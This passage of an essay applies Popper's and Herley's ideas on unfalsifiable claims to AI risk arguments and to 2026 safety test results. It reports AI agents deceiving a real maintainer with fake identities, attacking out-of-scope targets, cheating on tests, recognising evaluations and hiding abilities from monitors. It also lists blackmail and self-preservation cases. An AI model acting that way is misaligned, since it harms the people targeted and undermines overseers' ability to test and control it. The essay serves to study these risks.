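| Alignment is sufficient for safety | An aligned system that causes a disaster | Yes |
| Alignment is necessary for safety | An unaligned system that never causes one | No, while the system is still running |
| Alignment is necessary for ten years of safety | An unaligned system that causes none for ten years | Yes |

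Assumptions about what a superintelligence could do resemble assumptions about attackers. A single escape would refute the claim that no AI can get out of a particular sealed computer. But an AI's failure to escape would not refute the claim that a superintelligence could get out of any sealed computer, since that AI might have been too weak or might not have tried.

An AI company could also define safety as passing an agreed inspection of the system's goals. Alignment would then be necessary for safety by definition, but the company would still need a separate argument that systems which fail the inspection cause disasters.

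### The ratchet

Herley concludes that security advice can only accumulate, and he compares the effect to a ratchet. Each new attack, or even a plausible story about one, is a reason to add a precaution, but no observation is a reason to drop one, because a precaution that seems to do nothing may still stop a future attack.

Herley claims that nobody gets any feedback on whether the usual password rules work, not that the rules are useless. Nobody can rank the rules either. If one rule rests on the assumption that thieves watch people type, and another on the assumption that they steal files, people can only judge which assumption sounds more plausible. In a survey, 231 security experts disagreed widely about which advice to ordinary users mattered most.

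The accumulated rules may even be impossible to follow. Using a different random password for every account is sufficient to stop a theft at one company from exposing the person's other accounts. But someone with 100 accounts and passwords of 40 random bits each would have to remember 4,525 bits, 4,000 for the passwords and 525 for which password belongs to which account. That is like memorising the first 1,362 digits of π.

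Suppose researchers come to regard a dozen conditions as necessary for a safe superintelligence, such as a full understanding of the system's reasoning and a proof that its goals will never change, and suppose no system could meet all twelve. If every condition is necessary, nobody can build a safe superintelligence. But if some are only sufficient to prevent a particular danger, that conclusion doesn't follow, and no observation of a running system would reveal that researchers had mistaken sufficient conditions for necessary ones.

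### Can evidence ever remove a precaution?

Herley's proof works only if a password can always still fail later. Suppose he closes his account at the retailer before anyone guesses the password. Its record is then complete, and it prevented harm for as long as it had anything to protect, so it was secure in his sense even though it broke the eight-character rule. A defender of the rule could call this luck. But if a lucky password isn't secure, security must depend on what thieves could have done as well as on what they did.

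AI companies retire their models too, and a retired model also has a complete record. If an unaligned model did no harm before its makers erased it, alignment was not necessary for *its* safety. This reasoning works well for a system that nobody could imagine surviving deletion, but badly for a superintelligence, which might have copied itself elsewhere or persuaded somebody to carry out its plans, so Herley's argument is strongest for the systems that people fear most.

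Engineers can also make a more modest claim, that a precaution improves safety without being necessary for it. They can then compare systems that have the precaution with systems that lack it. If those with it do better, the claim is established, and if they do worse, the opposite is. Herley is more interested in what happens when the two groups do equally well, which people often refuse to accept as a refutation. They can have good reasons for this:

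- The precaution may matter only when another one fails. Passengers on ships with and without lifeboats have the same experience until a ship sinks.
- Attackers adapt. They may ignore one weakness for years because another is cheaper to exploit.
- The harm may be too rare to show up. If it strikes one user in a million each year, investigators would have to follow about three million users for a year to have a 95% chance of seeing even one case.

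The figure of three million comes from the chance of seeing no case among n users, which is (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e⁻ⁿᵖ, where p is one in a million. This chance falls to 5% when np is about 3.

Herley's remedy is to state in advance when the precaution should make a visible difference. One could claim, for example, that when ships sink, those with lifeboats lose fewer passengers. A company could claim that when AI systems try to copy themselves off its computers, fewer succeed if a certain monitor is running. If equal numbers succeeded with and without the monitor, this would refute the claim and give the company a reason to drop the monitor.

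Companies can run comparisons like this on present systems, which exist in enormous numbers of copies. They can't safely do the same with superintelligences.

The security writer Bruce Schneier (2016) raised a more practical objection in *The Unfalsifiability of Security Claims*, where he called Herley's thesis "both true and not true". He agreed that it is easier to demand that all airport passengers take off their shoes than to argue that they needn't. But he thought people could still estimate what each measure costs and achieves, even if those estimates often rely more on judgment than on scientific method.

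In the comments under Schneier's post, Herley agreed that people should do this much more often. He thought the obstacle was the reply that a precaution is necessary "given a sufficiently motivated attacker", which can be used to override any finding that the precaution made no difference. "Given a sufficiently intelligent AI" can be used the same way. Herley added that wrongly believing a precaution is necessary is less serious if it requires one round of checking than if it requires two billion users to do something extra. Likewise, requiring a laboratory to produce a proof once would be a less serious mistake than permanently banning superintelligence, if either turned out to be unnecessary.

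Herley's result covers only refutation by observation, not by theory. He acknowledges that a claim of necessity fails if something outside the required set is provably safe. Suppose engineers build an unaligned superintelligence that can only submit mathematical proofs to a simple automatic checker, which tells people only whether each proof is valid. If the engineers could show that such a system will never cause a disaster, alignment would not be necessary for safety.

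Their argument would depend on the assumption that the system can't affect the world in any other way. That assumption is testable, because a single escape could refute it. Precautions can then be dropped as well as added, since a well-tested alternative is a reason to give up one that people had thought indispensable.

But such arguments have a poor record in computer security. In *Guarantees in Security*, Böhme (2024) gives the example of seL4, the core of an operating system, with 8,700 lines of code. Researchers wrote 200,000 lines of proof to show, among other things, that it kept secrets. Spectre appeared four years later. This attack works out secrets from tiny differences in how long a processor takes over its calculations, and the proof had not covered timing. A proof about the mathematical superintelligence might similarly overlook what it could achieve by choosing which theorems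 to prove, or by varying how long it took.

Böhme accepts Herley and van Oorschot's point that a proof covers a mathematical model and never the real system, but he thinks engineers can narrow the gap by learning from counterexamples. They should look for an attack that succeeds despite the defence, repair both the system and the method that missed the flaw, and repeat. He compares the method to a fishing net. Some fish will always slip through, but fishermen can use each escape to find the hole and mend it.

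This procedure improves claims that a defence is sufficient. It does not identify unnecessary defences, because its only counterexamples are successful attacks. It also requires engineers to survive each counterexample. At a hacking contest in 2024, one man broke into all four major web browsers, and their makers repaired the flaws. Engineers could go through many such rounds with AI systems too weak to do lasting damage, but a superintelligence that escaped from its sealed computer might not leave them time for another round.

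## What can tests and incidents with present systems establish?

Nobody can safely test the claim about superintelligence directly, but engineers can test the AI systems that already exist. Each result is a basic statement of what a particular system did at a particular time and place. One report of a system doing X verifies the claim that "some system, in some conditions, does X", but engineers cannot verify "this system will never do X" however many reports they collect. Critics and defenders of the AI risk claims disagree most about whether such reports can refute a theory about systems that nobody has built.

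### Nineteen actions in ten runs

On 28 July 2026, security staff at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new AI models, noticed unusual data leaving their research systems. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that the institute had been comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks where an AI agent has to solve a security challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data. Testers ran seven models 122 times in all. They had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the classifiers, which are filters that developers normally use to block dangerous activity.

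In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's model Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and created fake identities to press a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

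Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, so the incident verifies the claim that some AI agent has tried to deceive a real person, without being told to, in order to complete a task. It also refutes the universal claim that AI agents never try this unless told to.

A test verifies only that a behaviour can occur under the conditions of that test. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge within the rules, so a critic can reasonably say that AISI pushed it into breaking them. But agents also broke the rules in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended. Those runs verify the stronger claim that an agent sometimes breaks the rules even when it could succeed without doing so. Testers can check other explanations of this kind by removing the supposed cause and seeing whether the behaviour still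 occurs.

Another excuse was that AISI had not specifically told the agents to stay off the open internet. In September AISI reported on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which it had tested entirely in simulation, again without classifiers. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed an attack on software outside the scope of the test in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its own, and GPT-5.5 never did. AISI then changed the instructions to put everything off limits except the local systems it listed, but Astra still occasionally attacked other simulated targets. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* adds that Astra sometimes reasoned that an action was out of scope but took it anyway because it seemed harmless or nobody had explicitly forbidden it.

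One such run would have been enough to verify the existence claim. The percentages show how often it happened in this simulation, and AISI thinks their main limitation is that the model may have noticed it was in a simulation. An agent that thinks nobody can be hurt may behave worse than it otherwise would, so 29.2% is not an estimate of how often Astra does this in ordinary use. In July the people were real, but AISI could not be certain when the agent understood that.

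### When a solved task is not a success

A report that a model solved a task can be wrong. AISI has studied what it calls cheating, in which a model pursues a goal by unintended or unauthorised means. A cheating model may seem to have an ability when it has only exploited a flaw in the test. The Decoder reports cheating rates for five models, ranging from 7.8% of runs for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% (67 of 475) for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The models did not reliably admit to cheating when asked. Testers therefore have to examine what a model did before they accept that it solved the task, much as Popper's jury examines evidence before giving a verdict.

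AISI found that every model it tested for cheating tried to cheat. A few observations can verify this numerically universal statement, but they do not verify "all AI models cheat", which also covers models that nobody has built.

### Adding demonstrations together

On 1 December 2026 AISI published results from its hardest cyber range so far, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. Unlike in earlier ranges, AISI had not planted a route into the network. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra gained control of the target in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median run for GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

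So one AI has tried to deceive real people without being told to, and another can break into a well-defended network. It is tempting to conclude that there is an AI that does both, but that does not follow. With F for the first property and G for the second,

∃x Fx ∧ ∃x Gx does not entail ∃x (Fx ∧ Gx)

Somebody alive is over 110, and somebody alive has run a marathon in under two hours and five minutes, but they are not the same person.

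GPT-6 Astra both solved Zero Energy and attacked targets outside its scope in the September simulation, but these results do not show that it would break into a hardened company network against instructions. In Zero Energy, AISI had told it to break in. When it disobeyed instructions in September, its targets were simulated open-source projects rather than a network of that kind.

The remedy is to test the combination in a single run, as Zero Energy did for technical skills. Its agents received only a goal and had to form hypotheses, design experiments and build their own tools to reach it. Their success showed that one system can combine these skills over many hours, which separate tests could not have shown.

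But no security team was watching the simulated network, and a fault in the set-up gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre as saying that the results are not "proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organization today".

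None of this amounts to disempowerment. If an AI broke into a hundred companies against its operators' orders, that would be a disaster for the companies, but humanity would still control its own future. The results do weaken some arguments against the possibility claim, such as the argument that an AI could not disempower humanity because no AI could deceive people or work for hours without help. But refuting an argument against the possibility claim does not verify that claim.

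### Three hundred clean runs

At a 1969 software engineering conference, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra said that testing shows the presence, not the absence, of bugs. This is Popper's asymmetry applied to computer programs. One failed test verifies that a program has a bug, but verifying that it has none would require checking every possible input.

Even a finite number of inputs can be too many to check. A circuit that multiplies two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible input pairs, and testing all of them at a billion per second would take about 585 years. An AI agent that reads documents and acts on a network can encounter far more situations than that.

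Statistics offers something weaker than proof. Suppose testers run a system 300 times, independently, in conditions like those in which people will use it, and see no failures. If the system really failed in 1% of runs, the chance of this result would be

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

or slightly less than one in twenty. The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. They can't say that it is zero. The calculation is the same as for the harm that strikes one user in a million: n clean runs leave room for a failure rate of up to about 3/n, as long as n is fairly large.

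| Clean runs | Highest failure rate left open at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 9 | 28% |
| 46 | 6.3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 3 million | One in a million |

AISI's figures show that a few test runs without a failure prove little about a model's safety. In July, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs, or 21%. The five models other than Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol took no such actions in 44 runs between them, about nine each. But nine runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of 28%, so they do not show that any one of those models was safer than Mythos 5. Similarly, GPT-5.5's rate of zero in the September figures came from a smaller set of tests, as Eastern Eye notes. Ruling out a rate as high as GPT-5.6 Sol's 6.3% would take about 46 runs without a failure.

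A 1% failure rate can also mean many failures. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a report on the company's own safety tests, mentions a simulation that used more than 54,000 tasks from its internal coding work. A system with a 1% failure rate would fail about 540 of them.

The formula assumes the runs are independent, but some of AISI's runs in July were not. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts and files it left behind. When one run can influence the next, 300 runs may provide much less information than 300 independent ones.

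Testers also have to notice a failure when it happens. In four incidents during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic's AI model, Claude, reached the open internet. Anthropic had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. Anthropic then looked for further cases by using Claude to review 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged. The review found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

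The search covered a finite set of transcripts, so it could in principle settle whether they contained another serious incident. But finding the four known cases is only modest evidence that the search was reliable, because a scanner that missed 40% of cases would still find all four about 13% of the time. The July incident at AISI, which also involved an Anthropic model, was outside the search.

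Tests may also miss kinds of failure that nobody has thought of. AISI used information from earlier incidents to assess GPT-6 Astra, and described finding failures that had not occurred in earlier models as "an urgent and open technical question".

### When the model knows it is a test

The 1% limit holds only for conditions like those the testers sampled. OpenAI and AISI both compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol and got opposite results. In OpenAI's simulation of internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol, and OpenAI concluded that Astra was better at staying within its authorised scope. In AISI's simulation, Astra completed attacks outside its scope more than four times as often as Sol. Both results can be correct because the two organisations tested the models on different tasks under different conditions. Six days after publishing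 its system card, OpenAI expanded its account of these limits and noted that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

The hardest condition to reproduce in a test is the model's belief that it is not being tested. Suppose a model recognises 270 of 300 tests and behaves well in those only because it recognises them. The other 30 are the only evidence of how it behaves when it thinks the situation is real, and even if all 30 are free of failures, they cannot rule out a failure rate of nearly 10%. If the model recognises all 300, the tests set no limit on that rate.

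This problem may be growing. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra. The blogger thezvi quoted this finding in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* and thought it safe to assume that later models in the line would always recognise evaluations unless OpenAI changed course. That assumption goes well beyond the finding, but if it were correct, clean test results would be nearly worthless as evidence of how those models behave in real use.

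A low score on a test of ability is open to a similar doubt. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could deliberately underperform without being detected when testers instructed it to evade monitoring. This verifies that the model can hide an ability, but not that it does so on its own initiative. Even a model that is trying to succeed may fail only because the testers used the wrong method or stopped too soon. AISI warned that its Zero Energy results were a minimum, since better tools, a bigger budget or a human steering the agent might have improved them.

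### Arguments that a system is safe

Tests that find no problems cannot verify that a system is safe, so evaluators have turned to safety cases. In 2024, AISI announced that it would sketch safety cases for models more advanced than any that then existed. It used the term to mean a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting, either during training or in use, so the conclusion is much narrower than "this system will never do harm".

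One type of safety case argues that a system is *unable* to do something dangerous. AISI published a template for such arguments about cyber attacks in November 2024. A simple example might be:

- Any system that can carry out a serious cyber attack can solve these test tasks.
- This system cannot solve them, even when skilled testers do their best to help it.
- Therefore this system cannot carry out a serious cyber attack.

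The argument is valid, so if both premises are true, the conclusion must be true. But one system that failed the tasks and still carried out a serious attack would refute the first premise, and one genuine success on the tasks would refute the second.

If a developer had used Zero Energy as its only test task, it would have concluded from this argument that GPT-5.6 Sol could not carry out a serious attack, because the model failed every attempt. Yet GPT-5.6 Sol had completed attacks on out-of-scope software in 6.3% of AISI's simulated runs. If those attacks count as serious, the first premise is false. GPT-6 Astra solved Zero Energy, so for that model the second premise is false.

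The developer of a capable system has to argue instead that its safeguards will prevent harm. OpenAI, for example, isolated GPT-6 Astra more strictly inside the company and monitored its work for signs of misaligned behaviour. To conclude that no serious attack will succeed, a safety case would need a premise such as "the monitor will catch every serious attempt in this deployment, and people will stop it in time". Clean tests cannot verify that premise either. A safety case helps by stating each such premise separately, so that critics can look for a counterexample. The argument itself may also contain a mistake, as Ord and his colleagues warned about assurances that an accelerator was safe.

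### The charge against Yudkowsky and Soares

Verifying that present systems do harmful things, or failing to find that they do, does not settle what far more capable systems would do. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, published in November 2025 by Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, argues that Yudkowsky and Soares have no theory that evidence from present systems could test. Barnett had complained about MIRI on LessWrong the year before. The three founded the AI company Mechanize, and they open by saying that critics accuse their work of threatening to destroy the world.

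Barnett and his co-authors read Yudkowsky and Soares as predicting that everyone will die because anything like current training methods will produce AIs with preferences very different from ours. They argue that this prediction is credible only if it follows from a theory supported by evidence. They call the theory "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes no testable predictions about earlier systems.

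The conditional claim about superintelligence is falsifiable in Popper's sense, because a superintelligence could be built and people could survive it. The charge that the claim is "functionally" unfalsifiable means that nothing people observe before a superintelligence is built could count against it.

In the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares do offer evidence from present systems. The essay lists six items:

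- Claude Opus 4 blackmailed, schemed, wrote worms (programs that copy themselves between computers) and left itself messages.
- Several models chose to kill a human to preserve themselves, in a hypothetical scenario that Anthropic had constructed.
- Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on coding tasks.
- Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, made wildly antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler".
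- ChatGPT became extremely sycophantic after an update.
- Language models drove some users to delusion, psychosis and suicide.

Yudkowsky and Soares say that these cases look just like what their "alien drives" theory predicts, and unlike what one would expect if making AIs nice were easy. Barnett and his co-authors answer that every case is distinctly human, since people also cheat and flatter, and Hitler was a person. They add that such behaviour is rare.

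Each side compares the evidence with a different rival theory. The six cases count against the view that making AIs nice is easy, but they don't establish whether the drives behind them are alien or human, because people with bad motives do such things too. One commenter in the discussion under *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* on the Effective Altruism Forum thought the distinction did not matter, because a single superintelligent human would also be dangerous. Another replied that this was a different argument from Yudkowsky and Soares's. Refuting the alien-drives theory would therefore not refute every reason for fearing superintelligence.

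### Does good behaviour count?

Barnett and his co-authors also point out that many millions of people use AI every day, often in situations not covered in the models' training. People rarely, if ever, catch these models plotting to kill everyone. They say the theory of Yudkowsky and Soares "would most naturally predict" such plotting.

Yudkowsky and Soares had already answered this. They call language models "noisy sources of evidence", because companies train them repeatedly to sound friendly, and many different goals could lead an AI to play a friendly part. The essay replies that the same argument applies to a colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office. She might be planning to poison everyone, but nobody should believe that without specific evidence.

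Suppose, for illustration, that a model with alien drives would behave badly in 5% of tests of a certain kind, and a model with harmless drives in 1%. One bad result then favours the alien-drives theory by 5 to 1, while one good result favours the harmless-drives theory by only 99 to 95. So Yudkowsky and Soares are right that good behaviour can be weak evidence. But if the tests are independent, about 39 good results cancel one bad one, so the number of good results matters too.

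If Yudkowsky and Soares count bad behaviour as evidence for the theory, they must also count good behaviour as evidence against it. By the averaging rule that TurnTrout applied to MIRI's confidence, if the six cases made the theory more probable, their absence would have made it slightly less probable.

Most conversations with a chatbot are not tests of this kind, though. A model that planned to kill everyone would have little reason to reveal the plan while helping somebody write a letter, and a model too weak to succeed might have no such plan. If a theory implies that an AI will show certain drives only when it could act on them, harmless conversations today do not contradict it.

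### What a theory has to say beforehand

A failed prediction refutes a theory only if the theory entailed the prediction, usually with the help of other assumptions. Let T be the theory of alien drives, B the assumption that present systems are capable enough to reveal such drives, and p the prediction that testers will find certain behaviour in these systems. If T and B together entail p, a false p shows only that T and B are not both true, as in Popper's example of the thread, so a defender of T can give up B and keep T. But if she gives up B only after the test, she has to accept that finding the behaviour in a test of the same kind would not have supported T either.

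"Most naturally predict" is weaker than "entail". Barnett and his co-authors can use the millions of harmless conversations to refute the theory only if they can derive from it that some of those conversations should have revealed a plot.

They also complain that Yudkowsky and Soares did not predict today's language models, or that systems this capable would be easy to make friendly, but said afterwards that their theories had always been compatible with both. But failing to predict something is not the same as predicting its opposite. If the theory implied nothing either way about friendly chatbots, then friendly chatbots neither refute nor support it, and there is little reason to be confident in a theory that predicts nothing about any system people have tested.

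Another forum commenter defended the theory by arguing that some dangerous behaviour may appear only in very capable systems. He also complained that when researchers produce such behaviour in weaker systems, people dismiss the experiment as artificial, although its purpose was to show that the behaviour was plausible. His complaint is fair against anyone who demands a demonstration and then rejects it. But if the behaviour appears only in very capable systems, the essay is right that present systems can't test the theory directly.

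A successful prediction supports a theory over its rivals only if the rivals did not also make it. One commenter applied this to reward hacking, in which an AI earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted. He denied that Yudkowsky or MIRI deserved credit for predicting it, because researchers had described examples before MIRI existed. In a 1998 experiment, a program learning to ride a simulated bicycle received rewards for moving towards a target but no penalty for moving away, so it rode in circles. Reward hacking in today's models supports any theory that predicts AIs will exploit badly designed rewards, including theories in which AI kills no one.

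Evidence can also bear on a theory by supporting or undermining its premises. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training an AI to evolution, which selected humans for having children but gave them a taste for ice cream that nobody could have predicted. The essay answers that evolution acts only on genes, which contain far less information than the brain, while gradient descent, the method used to train AI, adjusts every number in the network. The essay concludes that gradient descent is more like human learning than like evolution, and that a child raised where everyone condemns lending at interest will predictably condemn it too.

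A commenter disputed this comparison, and argued that although gradient descent adjusts every number in a model, engineers control it through simple rules for scoring the model and updating the numbers, which would easily fit in DNA. If so, engineers have much less control over the result than the essay suggests. Researchers can study this in present systems by checking how well they can predict a model's behaviour from its training.

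### Predictions already on record

When AISI built the cybersecurity test Zero Energy, it predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. This was a good example of a testable prediction because it had a deadline and an outcome that everyone could recognise. It failed before the year was over. The prediction was an expert forecast and did not follow from a theory about AI, so its failure refuted no such theory, but it did show that professional testers can underestimate these systems.

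Yudkowsky and Soares and their critics have made broader predictions, most of them without dates or numbers.

| Source | Prediction | What would count against it | Can present systems test it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares | AIs steer in alien directions that mostly, but not always, coincide with being helpful | Several generations of models with no such lapses | Yes, if both sides agree on what counts as a lapse |
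| Yudkowsky and Soares | A mature AI's preferences will almost certainly not match ours, however people train it | A mature AI whose preferences match ours | No |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Slow progress in AI will not make the outcome much safer | Remedies found in weaker systems that keep working in far stronger ones | Only in part |
| *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* | People get what they train for | Frequent behaviour that training was supposed to prevent | Yes |
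| *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* | AIs will go through a long stage in which they can sometimes resist control, and people will correct the problems they see | A sudden jump from controllable to unstoppable systems | Only in part |
| *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* | The most plausible risks have direct precedents in existing systems | A serious new danger without any precedent | Yes, as new systems appear |

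The events of 2026 fit both sets of predictions. In July an agent did things that its makers had presumably trained it not to do, which seems to count against "people get what they train for". But AISI thinks the agent did them to complete its task, which is what developers train agents to do. People then caught the agent, and AISI tightened its controls on internet access and began to introduce live monitoring. OpenAI likewise cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after finding in tests that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits. This is the process of correction that the essay describes. Yudkowsky and Soares can accept all of it, because they expect people to be able to correct weak systems but not strong ones.

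The essay also notes that models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5. Astra did better than its predecessor on OpenAI's measures but worse on AISI's, so whether that trend has continued depends on the test.

In a more useful test, both sides would read a developer's training plan before it trains its next model and write down how often they expect the model to break an explicit rule in situations new to it. If Barnett and his co-authors predicted one in 100,000 and Yudkowsky and Soares one in 100, a few thousand well-designed runs could show which figure was closer. Both sides would still have to say in advance whether they would accept a result against them as evidence about superintelligence.

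A bet is another way to commit to a prediction, but somebody who expects a disaster can't collect her winnings afterwards. Two commenters on the forum discussed a way around this, in which the one who expected drastic change would receive $1,000 immediately. If the world was still fairly normal at the end of 2034, he would pay back $2,000, adjusted for growth in world share prices. Ignoring that growth, the bet is fair to him if he thinks there is a 50% chance that money will have lost its value by then. But money could lose its value either because everyone was dead or because AI had made everything abundant, so the bet would test how soon he expects AI to transform the world, not whether he is right that it is dangerous.

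## Does it count against a claim that no observation could refute it?

Barnett and his co-authors meant "unfalsifiable" as a criticism, and people often make the same criticism of the claim that some AI will disempower humanity. As long as humans exist, nothing they observe can contradict that claim. Popper excluded purely existential claims, which are even harder to refute, from empirical science, but he did not conclude that they were false or impossible to discuss sensibly.

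### A verse that summons the Devil

Some critics thought it perverse to exclude bare existence claims from science. In *Conjectures and Refutations*, Popper (1962) answered them with the claim that there is a finite series of Latin elegiac couplets (a two-line verse form) which, if pronounced in the right way at a certain time and place, is immediately followed by the appearance of the Devil. He described the Devil as "a man-like creature with two small horns and one cloven hoof" so that observers could recognise him.

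One successful recital would verify the claim, but no number of failed ones could refute it, because there is always another poem, pronunciation or place to try. Some of Popper's positivist friends, who thought that any verifiable statement was empirical, told him that this one was empirical but false. He asked why they thought it false, since no observation could show that it was.

He then argued that they ought to believe it. Rudolf Carnap, a leading member of the Vienna Circle, had developed a theory of how probable evidence makes a hypothesis. In an infinite universe, or a large enough one, Popper wrote, every purely existential claim is "almost logically true", to use Carnap's phrase. A simple calculation makes this plausible. Suppose that n people recite poems in different parts of the universe, and that each recital independently has a chance p of summoning the Devil. Then

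P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each recital has a one-in-a-billion chance of success, a billion recitals give a 63% chance of at least one success, and ten billion give more than 99.99%. However small the chance per recital, the probability of at least one success approaches 1 as the number of recitals grows without limit. A million failures would not lower this limit, because infinitely many recitals would remain.

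Popper concluded that anyone who treats the claim as empirical and believes whatever is probable has every reason to accept it. To reject it, one has to classify it as non-empirical and argue against it on grounds other than observation.

The calculation assumes that p is not zero. Someone who is 99% sure that no recital anywhere could be followed by the Devil will never give the claim a probability above 1%, however large the universe is. But Popper's wording makes it hard to be so sure, because the Devil only has to appear *after* the poem, even by coincidence. If atoms could ever form a creature with horns and a hoof by accident, then in an infinite universe with infinitely many recitals, this would almost certainly happen at the end of a poem somewhere.

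### One planet and a limited number of machines

No number of harmless systems would refute the claim that some AI will disempower humanity, which in this way resembles the claim about the Devil. But it concerns a single species and the limited number of AIs that people will build, so the size of the universe doesn't make it probable. If each AI independently had a one in a million chance of taking over, the chance of at least one takeover would be about 0.1% for a thousand AIs and 63% for a million. The probability depends on how many AIs are built and how likely each is to take over, and neither can be inferred from the claim's logical form.

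The argument that at least one AI is bound to take over if people build enough of them repeats Popper's step on a smaller scale. It works only if the systems are independent, and copies of the same model are not. If one copy has harmless goals, the others probably do too, so a million copies may be closer to one trial than to a million independent ones.

The infinite-universe argument does apply if the claim doesn't name humanity. Suppose the universe contains infinitely many civilisations that build AI, each with the same small, independent chance of losing control to it. Then "somewhere, at some time, an AI disempowers the species that built it" is almost certainly true. But this would hold even if each civilisation's chance, including ours, were one in a trillion, so the claim gives people on Earth no reason to worry.

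The AI claim also comes with a proposed mechanism. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training gives AIs drives nobody intended, and that a superintelligence could act on them. The claim about the Devil comes with no explanation of how a poem could produce a creature with a cloven hoof. A mechanism does not make a claim true, but it gives critics something to examine. Someone who doubts the claim about the Devil can only try more poems, but critics of the AI claim can study existing systems to see whether training produces such drives.

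### What should "empirical" mean?

William Kneale objected in 1974 to Popper's use of the word "empirical" (quoted in Oseroff 2017, *An objection from intuition or normal use of terms*). Kneale found it strange to call laws empirical because experience can refute them, while refusing the word to existence claims, which experience can establish. If the word applied to either, he saw "a much better case for applying it to those which may be established empirically". By Kneale's standard, the claim that some AI will disempower humanity is empirical, since extinction caused by an AI would establish it.

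Oseroff defends Popper by pointing out that scientists often have good reasons to change the meaning of everyday words. In an example he borrows from Carnap, "fish" once meant roughly any animal that lives in water, but zoologists now use it only for cold-blooded vertebrates that have gills throughout their lives. Oseroff agrees that people need a positive reason to give up an ordinary meaning. Popper's reason was that the ordinary meaning of "empirical" would include the claim about the Devil.

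Popper admitted that he could easily have amended his criterion to include claims that experience can verify. He would also let an existence claim into science once investigators had accepted a report that entailed it, though he thought it would then be of interest only because it refuted a law. For example, an accepted report of a sea-serpent on view in the British Museum would entail "there exists a sea-serpent" and refute "there are no sea-serpents". But he denied that a claim is empirical just because it follows from an empirical report, since every tautology follows from the report too.

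Kneale is probably right about ordinary usage. But his objection concerns only what to call existence claims, and whether we call the prediction of an AI takeover "empirical" does not affect how likely a takeover is.

### A claim and its negation

Carl Hempel objected that under a criterion like Popper's, the negation of a scientific statement would often be unscientific. "There is no perpetual motion machine" would be scientific because a working machine would refute it, but "there is a perpetual motion machine" would be metaphysical because no observation could refute it. It seems odd that only one of the two answers to the same question should be scientific.

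Popper asked readers to imagine all the statements of a language as a square with a horizontal line across it, testable statements above the line and untestable ones below. He accepted that negating a statement may move it across the line, but held that this never turns it into nonsense. According to Oseroff, Carnap disagreed because he applied his own criterion to whole languages, and any language that contains a sentence also contains its negation. Popper, by contrast, was sorting the sentences within a language.

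"No AI will ever disempower humanity" is falsifiable, since a takeover would refute it. That does not make it more believable than the claim that some AI will. A statement can be testable without having passed a serious test, and as far as anyone knows, nobody has yet run an AI that was able to take over. Popper thought that scientists value universal laws because laws can explain particular events. "No AI will ever disempower humanity" would not explain why a given system had proved harmless. That would require a theory of what makes AIs safe.

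### Laws that cannot contradict each other

In *Popper on Scientific Statements*, Stove (1978) attacked the idea that scientific statements only deny that something exists. He argued that two such denials can never contradict each other. "There are no non-black ravens" and "there are no black ravens" conflict only when combined with the claim that there is at least one raven, which asserts existence. If scientific statements were all such denials, no two scientific theories could conflict, yet scientists often have to choose between theories that do.

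Popper had made the same observation about white and black swans. He also did not think every scientific statement denies that something exists, since basic statements assert that something exists at a particular place. Stove acknowledges in a note that Popper counted basic statements as empirical and implied that they could contradict one another.

In *Stove on Popper's Scientific Statements*, Rowan and Smithson (1980) replied that Stove had treated statements in isolation from their context in science. Scientists combine laws with the knowledge that certain things exist. For example, Newton's theory implied that the planets disturb one another's orbits and so depart slightly from Kepler's laws. Newton's theory and Kepler's laws would not conflict in a universe without planets, but astronomers know that there are planets.

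Stove's point matters for claims about AI. "No AI ever disempowers humanity" and "no superintelligence built with current techniques leaves anyone alive" each only deny that something exists, so both can be true even though they sound like opposites. They contradict each other only if somebody builds such a superintelligence, which Yudkowsky and Soares are campaigning to prevent.

### Attaching a claim to a good theory

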